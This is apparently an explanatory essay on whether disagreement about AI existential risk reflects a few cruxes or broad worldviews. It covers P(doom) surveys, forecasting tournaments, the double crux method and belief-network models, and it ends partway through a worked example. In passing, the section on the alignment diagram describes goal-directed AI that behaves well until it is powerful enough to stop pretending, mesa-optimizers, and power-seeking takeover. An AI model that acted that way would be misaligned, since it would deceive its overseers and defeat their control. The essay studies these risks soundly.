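# Does disagreement about AI risk come down to a few cruxes or to broad differences in worldview?

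## Two answers to why people disagree about AI risk

The debate over AI risk is about the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A person's credence in this claim, the probability they give it, is nicknamed P(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts with two computer scientists at opposite extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

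People still disagreed about AI risk in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026) quotes that figure in *The problem with P(doom)* and wonders whether people simply make such numbers up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who has long worked on making AI systems pursue what people intend, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Mathematicians are also divided. Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research just after winning a Fields Medal, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone, and founded a safety institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the institute's advisory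 panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Climate change had always bothered him more, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed.

### How large the gap is

These people were answering slightly different questions, so their numbers are hard to compare. Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are easier to compare because everyone in it forecast the same events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions of up to two years. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

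The people behind each median disagreed among themselves. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. No one has a good base rate either (how often something has happened in past cases judged to be similar), and people disagree about which cases are similar.

The numbers also depend on how the question is asked. In a companion survey, the median member of the public gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 when answering in percentages. When the question used odds and included examples of very rare events, the median fell to about one in 30 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably more consistent with small probabilities, but nobody ran the comparison on them, so the exact size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

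A credence of 3% means odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.38% means about 1 to 262, so the two medians differ by a factor of eight in odds. Forecasters often use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A factor of eight is three doublings. A single proposition could account for all three if the experts believed it, the superforecasters did not, and it mattered enough. Twelve small judgments, each multiplying the odds by 1.19, could also account for them. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two medians alone.

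### A few decisive propositions

One answer is that disagreement about a few propositions explains most of the gap between optimists, who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and pessimists, who think it is a serious possibility or likely. If the two groups came to agree on those propositions, they would give nearly the same probability of catastrophe, even if they still disagreed about other things. This answer is wrong if agreement on the best candidate propositions would leave most of the gap, measured in log-odds.

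Such a proposition is called a crux, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. If two people disagree about a proposition and it is a crux for both, it is a double crux. *Crux*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and who would otherwise work on something else.

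The entry takes its example from Buck Shlegeris, who in January 2020 told a student club at Stanford which beliefs kept him in his job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He named five:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do all the intellectual work humans do, would transform a world like the present one (95%).
- It is plausibly less than fifty years away, and nothing equally disruptive will come first (60%).
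- Thinking ahead about its technical problems does some good (70%).
- Developers will use good safety methods if they have them (70%).
- His own research was of the useful kind (50%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier beliefs hold, so multiplying them gives about 14% for all the beliefs together. Rejecting any one belief is enough to reject the argument. On the second belief, for example, Shlegeris said he would have rethought his plans if he had learned that AGI could not arrive within fifty years.

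Shlegeris's list is a good example of how to lay out one's reasons, but it supports the few-cruxes answer less than it seems to. He was explaining a choice of career, and some beliefs that support that choice don't raise the risk. For example, if developers will readily adopt good safety methods, safety research is more worthwhile but catastrophe is less likely. He also remarked that 14% was somewhat below his actual enthusiasm for the work, so either some of the numbers were wrong or part of his motivation wasn't on the list.

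Conditional forecasts, the probabilities people would give to one event if another happened, give a better idea of how a crux can affect the main question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports such forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. They concern an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a lower bar than extinction. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gives it a 10% chance.

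Take two people who both accept these forecasts and who, to keep the arithmetic short, think one of the two scenarios must come true. One is 90% sure of rapid progress, the other 10% sure. Their credences in catastrophe are then

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

The two disagree only about the pace of progress, and news about it would bring them together. But whatever either of them believes about pace, their estimate of the risk stays between 2% and 10%, so pace alone can't explain views as extreme as Yampolskiy's or LeCun's. People with such views must also disagree about what happens if progress is rapid. The few-cruxes answer therefore needs at least one more proposition, probably one that is harder to test.

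### Many separate judgments

The rival answer is that the disagreement is the sum of many small differences. On this view, most of the reasons people give are considerations, which shift a person's estimate of the risk somewhat without settling it, and a person's opinion on one is a poor guide to their opinion on another. This answer is wrong if two or three propositions account for most of the disagreement, or if people's opinions on different considerations are strongly correlated.

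On the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett asked readers for the best article arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%, because he wanted to rebut it. He found this difficult because his disagreements were "all over the place", and he couldn't tell which of the twelve he listed would matter to readers. He doubted that AIs would suddenly turn on humans after a long period of good behaviour, that they would coordinate almost perfectly with one another against humanity, and that humanity would get only one try at making them safe. He also expected society to respond to the danger better than the pessimists did. Some of the twelve were moral questions, such as how bad it would be for humans to lose control at all.

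Barnett also accepted that AIs will eventually be vastly smarter and more powerful than humans, that they will probably have goals, quite possibly ones that differ from human goals, and that a dramatic transformation of the world within ten years is plausible. He agreed with the pessimists on all of these claims, which an outsider would pick first as the likely cruxes, so their disagreement came from something less obvious.

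The replies suggested that the other side's position was no more clearly defined. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, knew of no comprehensive, up-to-date article that he found reasonable. Another reader doubted that there was a single view to rebut.

But twelve disagreements can be listed separately without being independent, and there is reason to doubt that these are. If people made twelve independent judgments of equal weight, each equally likely to go either way, all twelve would line up for only about one person in two thousand. Most people would end up near the middle, with their optimistic and pessimistic judgments roughly cancelling. Since so many people are at both ends of the debate, either a few judgments carry great weight or something makes the small ones lean the same way.

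### One outlook behind many answers

That something could be a worldview, meaning a set of general expectations about how the world changes and which evidence to trust. These expectations would shape judgment on many separate questions, so Barnett's twelve points would all be effects of one underlying cause.

Shlegeris, who had just set out five numbered cruxes, also gave a good example of a broad difference in worldview. When a student asked where he disagreed with Christiano, he said that Christiano sees the world as made more of liquids than of solids. Christiano expects smooth change. He thinks AGI should be worth half a trillion dollars a year before it is worth a trillion, and that the history of economic growth is a fair guide to how fast things can change. This expectation affects views on how suddenly AGI will arrive, how much warning people will get and which research is worth doing,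 but no experiment will show whether such a general view of the world is correct.

So a third possibility is that the disagreement has a simple structure but is hard to state as a proposition. This overlaps with the few-cruxes answer, because if someone could state the outlook as a claim that both sides could check, it would become an ordinary crux, and a very powerful one. The possibility is false if people's answers to separate questions are unrelated, or if settling one narrow claim brings the sides together.

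### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the three apart in any particular dispute.

| Question | If a few cruxes carry the gap | If many judgments do | If one outlook does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does settling one claim move both sides? | Yes, a long way | A little | Hardly, since the outlook survives |
| Do the two sides name the same claims? | Yes | Only some of them | Perhaps, but with no agreement on what would settle them |
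| Do answers to separate questions go together? | Only where they depend on a crux | Weakly | Strongly, even across subjects |
| Do the sides read the same evidence in opposite ways? | Seldom | Here and there | Often, each in its usual direction |

The 2022 tournament illustrates how hard the tests are to apply. Participants argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. That seems to count against the few-cruxes answer, but participants may have discussed the cruxes without settling them. Some also complained afterwards that written comment threads were a poor place to examine anyone's assumptions.

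The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since been resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If the pace of AI progress is a crux, a surprise like that should have raised the superforecasters' credence in catastrophe. The institute did not report whether it did, but it found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they had been.

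It can be hard to tell whether two people name the same claims. Below Barnett's post, he and a reader argued at length over how much of the future's value would be lost if AIs with the wrong goals took over. The reader eventually estimated that 10–30% of the value would survive, and Barnett estimated 15%, so they had agreed all along on the point they seemed to be arguing about. Barnett's more unusual opinion was that waiting a hundred years for safe AI would itself lose half the value.

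The tournament results suggest that a common outlook shapes people's answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. A disagreement about how machines learn would not explain that pattern, but other things could. Some people may write down bigger numbers for any rare event. Friends and reading lists may also account for some of the pattern, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The risks may also really be connected. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel thought AI was so involved in every other route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

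Forecasters on the same panel interpreted one event in opposite ways when they answered a narrower question, about when a major government would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its model Mythos. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments don't need to restrict releases when companies do so voluntarily.

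Karger and colleagues suspect that people in the tournament were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which would help explain the stalemate. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, which couldn't soon be proved wrong, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This may be right, but even without bias, two careful people with different background beliefs can learn the same fact and reasonably move further apart. One split over Mythos is therefore weak evidence about people's outlooks. The evidence would be stronger if the same people split the same way over unrelated facts.

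## The double crux method and the objection that cruxes are rare

Two people can find out whether their disagreement has a crux by looking for one together. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, began teaching a technique for this around 2015. Duncan Sabien, who ran its curriculum, described the technique in *Double Crux* (2017). Most of his examples come from schools and offices, but he hoped it would also help people think about existential risk. If optimists and pessimists about AI could regularly find a double crux, that would be good evidence that their disagreement comes down to a few cruxes.

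### How the method works

Sabien's main example is school uniforms. One person believes that middle school students should wear them, and the other disagrees. Call this claim A. The two then look for another claim, B, which has to meet three conditions:

- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

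Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can't judge one another by their clothes as easily. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, the pair treat B as the new disagreement and look for a claim C beneath it, repeating this until they reach something they can research or test.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
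2. Make it specific. The pair define their terms and pick a test case. Instead of asking whether someone should be more outgoing, they ask whether he should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes alone, and then they compare lists. They also say aloud what would make them stop believing each claim.
4. Check that the crux is real. Each person imagines that B has gone against them and notices whether they still want to hold on to their view of A.
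5. Repeat.

The fourth step exists because people are often wrong about their own reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier distinguished the objection a person gives from their "true rejection", the one that keeps them from agreeing.

The pair can succeed without agreeing about uniforms. In Sabien's version for the center's handbook, also called *Double Crux* (2022), the goal is for both people to accept the same if-then statements. Here, they would agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They would then disagree only about whether uniforms prevent bullying, and someone can collect data on that.

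This assumes that a belief rests on other beliefs, that the person holding it can find them by introspection, and that at least one is so important that the person would give up the belief without it. In the handbook, Sabien says that any given belief is likely to have at least one crux. For a double crux, the opponent's view must depend on the same claim. The second if-then statement is harder to satisfy, because someone who accepts it has no other sufficient reason for uniforms, such as discipline or the cost of clothes.

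In the 2017 essay, Sabien considered two people who each have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are enough to support their belief. He advised them to say so and carry on as best they can. Each would have to lose four of the eight before their belief fell, so none of the eight is a crux by his definition. Sabien treated this as an awkward exception, but Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, thought it was the normal case.

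### Lewis's objections

Lewis published his criticism in October 2017 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. His main objection was that on hard questions a thoughtful person's credence comes from a balance of considerations, some on each side. One of his examples was the existence of God. He would still be fairly sceptical if someone convinced him that the argument from evil fails, because he has other reasons, and a believer who became convinced that it succeeds would probably have other reasons to keep believing. Since a double crux requires both people to have the same crux, double cruxes must be much rarer than cruxes. If one person in five has a crux on some question, both people will have one in only one pair in twenty-five, and many of those pairs won't have the same one.

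Cruxes can also be asymmetric. Lewis had bet money with the researcher Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Lewis expected to think much better of the institute if he lost, but he saw no reason for Shulman to think much worse of it if Shulman lost, since Shulman's good opinion might rest on other evidence.

Lewis's third objection was that the phrase "change one's mind" suggests moving from one side of 50% to the other, which is rarely the important difference. Someone at 51% is much closer to someone at 49% than to someone who is certain. The objection is particularly serious for AI risk. A person who gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a person who gives it 0.12% both think it probably won't happen, so neither has to cross 50% to agree with the other. Sabien's procedure does allow for differences in confidence, but Lewis replied that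 if any change in confidence counts as changing one's mind, then every consideration is a crux and the word is no longer useful.

He also proposed a test of whether people who say that they have found a crux really have. If giving up C would make someone give up B, then they think B can be true only if C is, so they can't be more confident of B than of C:

P(B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad and says their crux is that it would cause a recession, but is only 60% sure there would be a recession. If that is their crux, they wouldn't think the tax rise was bad without a recession, so they can be at most 60% sure that it would be bad. If they are still 90% sure, they must have other reasons, and the recession is a strong consideration rather than a crux. Lewis offered to bet, at five to one, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who knew the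 technique would fail this test.

### What a single concession is worth

Sabien and Lewis disagreed about how much of a belief depends on one claim. Log-odds make it possible to put numbers on this. Take a pessimist at 20%, the figure that the "concerned" side gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, and an optimist at 0.12%. With natural logarithms, their log-odds are

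ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39

ln(0.0012 / 0.9988) = −6.72

The gap is about 5.34, which means that the pessimist's odds are about 208 times the optimist's.

Suppose that ten independent considerations of equal weight make up the gap, as Lewis would expect. Each accounts for 0.534 of the difference in log-odds, a factor of about 1.7 in the odds. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's view on one of them, the pessimist's log-odds fall to −1.92, a credence of 12.8%. If the optimist instead adopts the pessimist's view on one, the optimist's log-odds rise to −6.19, or 0.20%.

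Now suppose one crux accounts for 80% of the gap, or 4.27. A pessimist who concedes it drops to 0.35%, and an optimist who concedes it rises to 7.9%. Only one can happen, since the claim is either true or false, but either way the two end up fairly close together.

| What a person concedes | Pessimist, starting at 20% | Optimist, starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal considerations | 12.8% | 0.20% |
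| Five of the ten | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| One crux worth 80% of the gap | 0.35% | 7.9% |

With ten equal considerations, the pessimist has to concede six to get down to 1%. This calculation assumes that the ten are independent. If several of them had a common cause, a concession on that cause would lower the pessimist's estimate much more than a concession on a single consideration.

The table also shows why it is hard to see progress in these debates. A fall from 20% to 12.8% looks like a real change of mind. A rise from 0.12% to 0.20% changes the odds by the same factor, but most observers would say that the optimist hadn't changed their mind. If the many-judgments answer is right, two people could settle one of their ten differences and both think the conversation had failed.

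Asymmetric cruxes make things harder still. Suppose the claim is that AI progress will be very fast, and that the two people hold these made-up views:

- The pessimist is 80% sure of fast progress, and puts the risk at 25% if progress is fast and 0.5% if it is slow.
- The optimist is 20% sure of fast progress, and puts the risk at 0.2% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow.

The pessimist and the optimist again have overall credences of about 20% and 0.12%, a gap of 5.34 in log-odds. If progress turns out to be slow, the gap shrinks to 1.61, and the speed of progress looks like the crux of the whole dispute. If progress turns out to be fast, the gap is still 5.11. The speed of progress is a crux for the pessimist but barely matters to the optimist, so how much of the disagreement it explains depends on whether progress is slow or fast.

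### Lewis's alternative

Lewis thought that good philosophers already had a better way to disagree, and he described it in four steps:

1. The two people notice that their credences differ a lot.
2. Each offers the considerations that most strongly push their own credence up or down.
3. They rank these by how much discussing each is likely to change someone's credence. That depends on how important the consideration is, how far apart they are on it and how firmly each of them holds their view.
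4. They discuss the considerations in that order, and move on when the next one looks more promising or time runs short.

Neither person has to find a decisive claim, and the two don't have to name the same claims. Following the third step can even mean avoiding a genuine double crux. In Lewis's example, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, argues about euthanasia with a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Both know that their moral theories are a double crux, but they also know that neither will give up a moral theory in an afternoon, so they discuss something else.

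The figures from the table show why this can be sensible. Suppose a conversation has a 2% chance of changing someone's mind about the crux worth 4.27, and a 30% chance of changing their mind about a consideration worth 0.53. The expected change is about 0.09 from discussing the crux and 0.16 from discussing the consideration. The conversation should therefore start with the consideration, even though it matters much less.

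Sabien thought Lewis's list overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. They agreed that people should be specific, curious and willing to be wrong, but Lewis believed these habits accounted for all of double crux's benefit.

### Tyre's reply

Eli Tyre, who had done more work on double crux in the previous year than anyone else at the center, agreed with much of this. He thought the technique was hard to use. He had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between members of the center's staff, who knew it very well. People often failed to find a double crux, but they didn't need one, because a crux for one person was useful. He thought most of the benefit came from using parts of the method in ordinary conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind. He wasn't convinced that double crux was the best framework, and he more often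 used an asymmetrical one. But when a pair found a double crux, they came away with the same model of the problem as well as the same answer.

His main disagreement was about how rare cruxes are. He accepted that sophisticated people usually have many reasons for a belief, but denied that this rules out a single crux. For example, he has many reasons to believe that gravity accelerates falling objects at about 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he learned that he was on the Moon, all of these reasons would become irrelevant, even though he wouldn't have to doubt the textbooks or the experiments. They all depend on one higher-level node, the assumption that he is on Earth, and his conclusion no longer follows if the link to that node breaks.

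Tyre suspected that many seemingly hopeless disagreements are like this. The two people accept the same evidence and disagree about which evidence *matters*, because one assumes that they are on Earth and the other that they are on the Moon. Each takes the assumption for granted, so neither mentions it. He suggested three signs that this is happening:

- One person is amazed by something the other takes to be a fact. In a conversation about open borders, one of them thought that opening the US border would hardly change the number of immigrants. They settled this with published statistics and a rough estimate.
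- One person accepts the other's best arguments without changing their view. Someone agrees that global warming will be terrible but doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they think that only large-scale engineering of the climate can help now.
- One person keeps returning to something that seems minor. A colleague is very upset that a remark was rude, and it emerges that she thinks rudeness makes discussion impossible.

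Tyre is right about the logic. Lewis inferred that a belief with many reasons behind it has no crux, but the Moon example shows that this doesn't follow. The example also passes Lewis's own test, since nobody is more confident of the 9.8 figure than of being on Earth.

It is less clear whether Tyre found the kind of crux that Sabien wanted. Sabien's pair start from a broad question about uniforms and work down to something more concrete that they can check, whereas Tyre's pair work up from particular reasons to the background assumption that makes those reasons persuasive. In the Moon example this does no harm, because the assumption is easy to check. A hammer dropped from 1.5 metres takes about 0.55 seconds to land on Earth and 1.36 seconds on the Moon, and people on both sides would accept the result.

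Something similar may well happen in the debate over AI. An optimist might argue that new technologies spread slowly, that societies have adapted to earlier ones, that past predictions of doom were wrong and that engineers fix faults as they appear. All four reasons depend on the assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies. A pessimist could accept that all four held in the past and still not be persuaded. The assumption is a crux by the usual definition, since an optimist who gave it up would have to rethink the whole question. But no simple test, like dropping a hammer, would settle whether it is true. It also affects what a person expects about jobs, economic growth and regulation, so it looks very much like Shlegeris's contrast between liquids and solids, and like a worldview.

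Tyre's reply answers the objection when the higher node is a claim that both sides know how to check, as in the argument over open borders. When they don't know how to check it, the higher node is mostly a worldview under another name. A worldview can still imply predictions that people can check one by one, but each result will change a person's confidence in it only a little, so the evidence will consist of many small considerations, much as Lewis described.

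### How often people find one

Lewis and Sabien did come close to finding a double crux about the method itself. Sabien agreed he would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, and would be inclined to stop working on it if the figure was 10–25%. Lewis also thought the technique couldn't work if cruxes were as rare as he believed, so they only needed to find out how often people can find double cruxes.

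In the center's workshop data, about half of the participants found a double crux. Lewis wasn't persuaded, because instructors were judging their own technique, participants had often paid a lot to learn it, and what people called a crux might only be a strong consideration. The center had also run an informal comparison at one workshop, where Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the group while Sabien talked to the other half about how honest discussions go wrong. The people who had learned double crux did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But only they had practised turning a disagreement into specific predictions, and that habit alone may explain the result. By the time of the handbook, Sabien still knew of no formal study of double crux.

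Even if the figure of one half is right, it probably doesn't carry over to AI risk. Dan, another member of the center's staff, expected double crux to be especially useful for disagreements such as two founders deciding whether to put most of their effort into their product, or two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party. These people want the same outcome, have to act soon and usually haven't worked out their reasons in detail. Tyre also thought the ideal case was a quick disagreement between people with similar goals about what to do. The best-known optimists and pessimists about AI, by contrast, have spent years working out their reasons and defending them in public.

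Sabien himself expected the method to help LessWrong readers less than the average workshop participant, because they try to base their beliefs on many pieces of evidence. Lewis argued that finding a crux should worry people, since it suggests that they have given one consideration too much weight. That seems too strong for AI risk, where some claims are more important than others. For example, most of the pessimists' other arguments wouldn't matter if AI systems never became much more capable than they are now. But both men expected careful people to have fewer cruxes, and many people who argue about AI risk are careful.

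### When people disagree about how to settle the question

A pair can also follow the method correctly and end up with a harder disagreement than the one they started with. Raemon (2017), in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, describes people who disagree about which frame to use for judging what is true. Each crux leads to a deeper one until they are arguing about the basis of knowledge, and it often isn't worth the effort to go on. Raemon thought the long dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson might be an example. One reader had twice tried double crux on a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although everyone involved was a utilitarian. Others replied that this was a success, because the pair had found out what they really disagreed about. They did understand their disagreement better, but this brought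 them no closer to resolving it.

Philosophers had been arguing about this problem for decades under the name of deep disagreement. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) observed that ordinary arguments need a background of shared beliefs, including shared ways to settle disputes. Two people who disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit can look in the record book, but if one of them doesn't trust record books in general, there is little point in continuing. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between background principles. In the dispute over racial quotas, Fogelin argued, the two sides could agree about all the history and statistics and still disagree, because one side thinks only individuals can have moral claims and the other thinks groups can too.

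Three decades before Sabien, Fogelin considered something like double crux, in which people bring their background principles into the open and discuss them directly. He thought this would fail because a person's principle belongs to "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with habits of thinking and acting. He concluded that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement, though he didn't claim that such disagreements are common.

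Arroyo (2024) argues in *What are Deep Disagreements?* that Fogelin conflated two ideas. In the first, the parties disagree over a single ultimate belief that nobody can give good reasons for or against. In the second, their whole systems of belief conflict, and every belief is open to argument, but each side offers reasons that the other doesn't accept. This is close to the difference between a crux and a worldview. Argument can't settle a clash over an ultimate belief, but it may resolve some disagreements between systems, depending on how much the systems have in common.

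Arroyo also mentions that Wittgenstein, whose ideas Fogelin was using, imagined meeting people who believed they had been to the Moon. Wittgenstein remarked that our whole system of physics forbids us to believe it. His notes were published as a book in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, which required no change to the laws of physics. A claim that seems to depend on an entire system of belief can still turn out to be an ordinary factual question.

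In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, Andrew Lugg (1986) replied to Fogelin that shared beliefs don't have to exist before an argument can succeed, because the argument often produces them. People find hidden weaknesses in their own views, borrow from their opponents and do further research, and gradually form a common position. Reason may therefore help to settle an issue later even if it can't settle it now.

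Disagreement about AI risk is only partly deep in Fogelin's sense. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is a question of fact, unlike whether groups have moral claims. But the two sides have no source that they both trust to settle it, and they don't even agree on a base rate. Lugg's reply suggests that they could come to agree on what counts as evidence as they learn more about AI, but he was describing a slow process, which four months of comment threads at the 2022 tournament barely tested.

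## Diagrams of the AI risk debate as networks of linked beliefs

People in conversation can examine only one or two claims at a time, so they easily miss how a person's beliefs depend on one another. A belief network is a diagram of these dependencies, with claims as nodes and links between claims that bear on each other. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used a diagram to lay out ways a self-improving AI might seize control from humanity, with a structure taken from published work on the subject. Two later projects tried to diagram the disagreement about AI risk.

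### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In August 2019, the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the debate and explained it in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). They thought many people had argued for AI risk but few had examined why someone might favour one argument over another. Their text discusses fifteen hypotheses, all phrased as questions, such as whether present machine learning methods will scale up to AGI. The diagram also has boxes for problems, catastrophe scenarios and research approaches, with arrows showing which boxes support or count against others.

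Cottier and Shah worked out their criteria for choosing hypotheses only in hindsight. They required an idea to be closely connected to the problem of AI systems that optimise against humans, and to have been explained well enough that they found it plausible. They left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as orthogonality, the idea that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

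The diagram's makers also chose the arrows informally. An arrow stands for a flow of evidence or a "soft relation", and the makers warned readers not to follow one blindly if they disagreed with the reasoning beside it. When a reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans losing out economically, one of the makers could only reconstruct the reason, having never written it down in detail. The reader also suggested another arrow, but the maker thought that connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

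The diagram did not explicitly cover when AGI would arrive or whether AI developers would be careful by default, which were two of the five cruxes that Shlegeris listed a few months later. Readers pointed out both gaps. The reply on developers was that this did seem like a real crux and that it would be good to expand the diagram to cover it. Shah expected developers to fix safety problems properly, while the reader had the impression that many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed.

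### One path through the diagram

One path in the diagram leads from a claim about what AGI will be like to a research agenda. It starts with the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent that pursues goals in new situations and acquires power and resources. Some classical AI theory suggests that it will. Eric Drexler argued instead that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, none of which has broad long-term goals. The diagram also includes the option to defer judgment, on the grounds that nobody understands agency well enough to answer.

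Someone who answers yes has more reason to think that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to foresee. If humans stop a goal-directed system from doing one harmful thing, it may find the nearest harmful alternative they haven't blocked. It may also behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. If so, testing and patching won't be enough, and researchers should aim for something close to a mathematical proof that the system is aligned, meaning it reliably does what its overseer intends. Someone who answers no can more easily accept watching for problems and correcting course along the way.

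Two researchers could argue for years about whether alignment needs proofs when their real disagreement is about agents. Cottier and Shah thought the question about agents was a strong crux for whether alignment needs proofs. But their diagram has no probabilities, so it can't show how much closer the two researchers would be if they agreed about agents, or how much either answer should raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

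In October 2021 a reader began rebuilding the diagram in software for belief networks, planning to add numbers next, and noticed that some arrows seemed to be missing. For example, having many useful AI services should make it easier for people to correct course, but no arrow joined those two boxes. The reader then asked whether anyone still used the diagram. An arrow may be left out of an informal drawing only to save space, but leaving it out of a quantitative network means that one claim has no direct bearing on the other, which affects the probabilities the network produces.

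### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

By then, a larger project was trying to turn the diagram into a quantitative model. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) collects the team's eight posts on a preliminary version, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the project's summary report. The team, which included Cottier, added claims from a literature review and consultations with experts. The model starts with analogies and general expectations about AI. It then covers how people might build high-level machine intelligence, how quickly its capabilities might grow, whether training might produce systems with goals of their own, and what safety research could do about this. It ends with ways humans could lose control.

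The number of nodes depends on how one counts, because most boxes in the top-level diagram contain networks of their own and some nodes are copied in several places. An arrow from one claim to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first would cause the second.

The software could hold probabilities, but the team first had to get them from experts. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021), Manheim explained that the team had tried its methods only on its own members. Before asking for numbers, the team wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by the same words, so it gave people cards with terms from the debate and asked them to sort the cards into groups and discuss their choices.

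One difficult term was "mesa-optimizer", which roughly means a system that arises inside a training process and pursues its own goals. Researchers disputed the definition, so if the team had asked whether mesa-optimizers would emerge, respondents would have been judging different claims. Manheim also thought that people who weren't already worried about mesa-optimizers probably couldn't give a useful answer, which would bias the results. This is a serious problem for comparing optimists with pessimists, because the questions use the pessimists' vocabulary.

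The team also recognised doubts that matched no particular question in the model, which it called "meta-uncertainties". These included how reliable long-term forecasts are, whether people had chosen the right past cases for comparison, and how much everyone had overlooked. The team planned to add these doubts separately, but they may be the main reason some optimists think the risk is low.

### Numbers for a different model

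Three people working on the project later put experts' numbers into a different model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) starts from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divides the risk from power-seeking AI into six probabilities, from the chance that such systems are feasible to the chance that a takeover would destroy humanity's prospects. Multiplying them gives the chance of catastrophe, as with Shlegeris's five beliefs. The paper's full model has about 150 objects, including some for broader considerations such as the fate of less intelligent species.

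The numbers came from AI safety researchers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's argument. Their median estimate of the risk was 9.15%, but the estimates varied greatly. The three modellers fitted a curve to the estimates, which implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question.

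These numbers show how much AI safety researchers disagreed with one another, but they don't compare opposing camps. Nobody seems to have filled in either Cottier and Shah's diagram or the larger model with numbers from both optimists and pessimists. Without them, the diagram and the model are evidence of which claims their makers thought important, but much weaker evidence of what causes the disagreement.

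### Five disagreements with one cause

A network can still represent things that a list of cruxes can't, and a small invented example is enough to show this. Let W be the belief that AI will change the world abruptly. A believer gives W a 90% chance and a doubter gives it 10%. There are also five more specific claims, about things like how quickly companies will adopt AI and how little warning people will get of new dangers. Each is 80% likely if W is true and 20% likely if W is false. The believer and the doubter then give each specific claim these probabilities:

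0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

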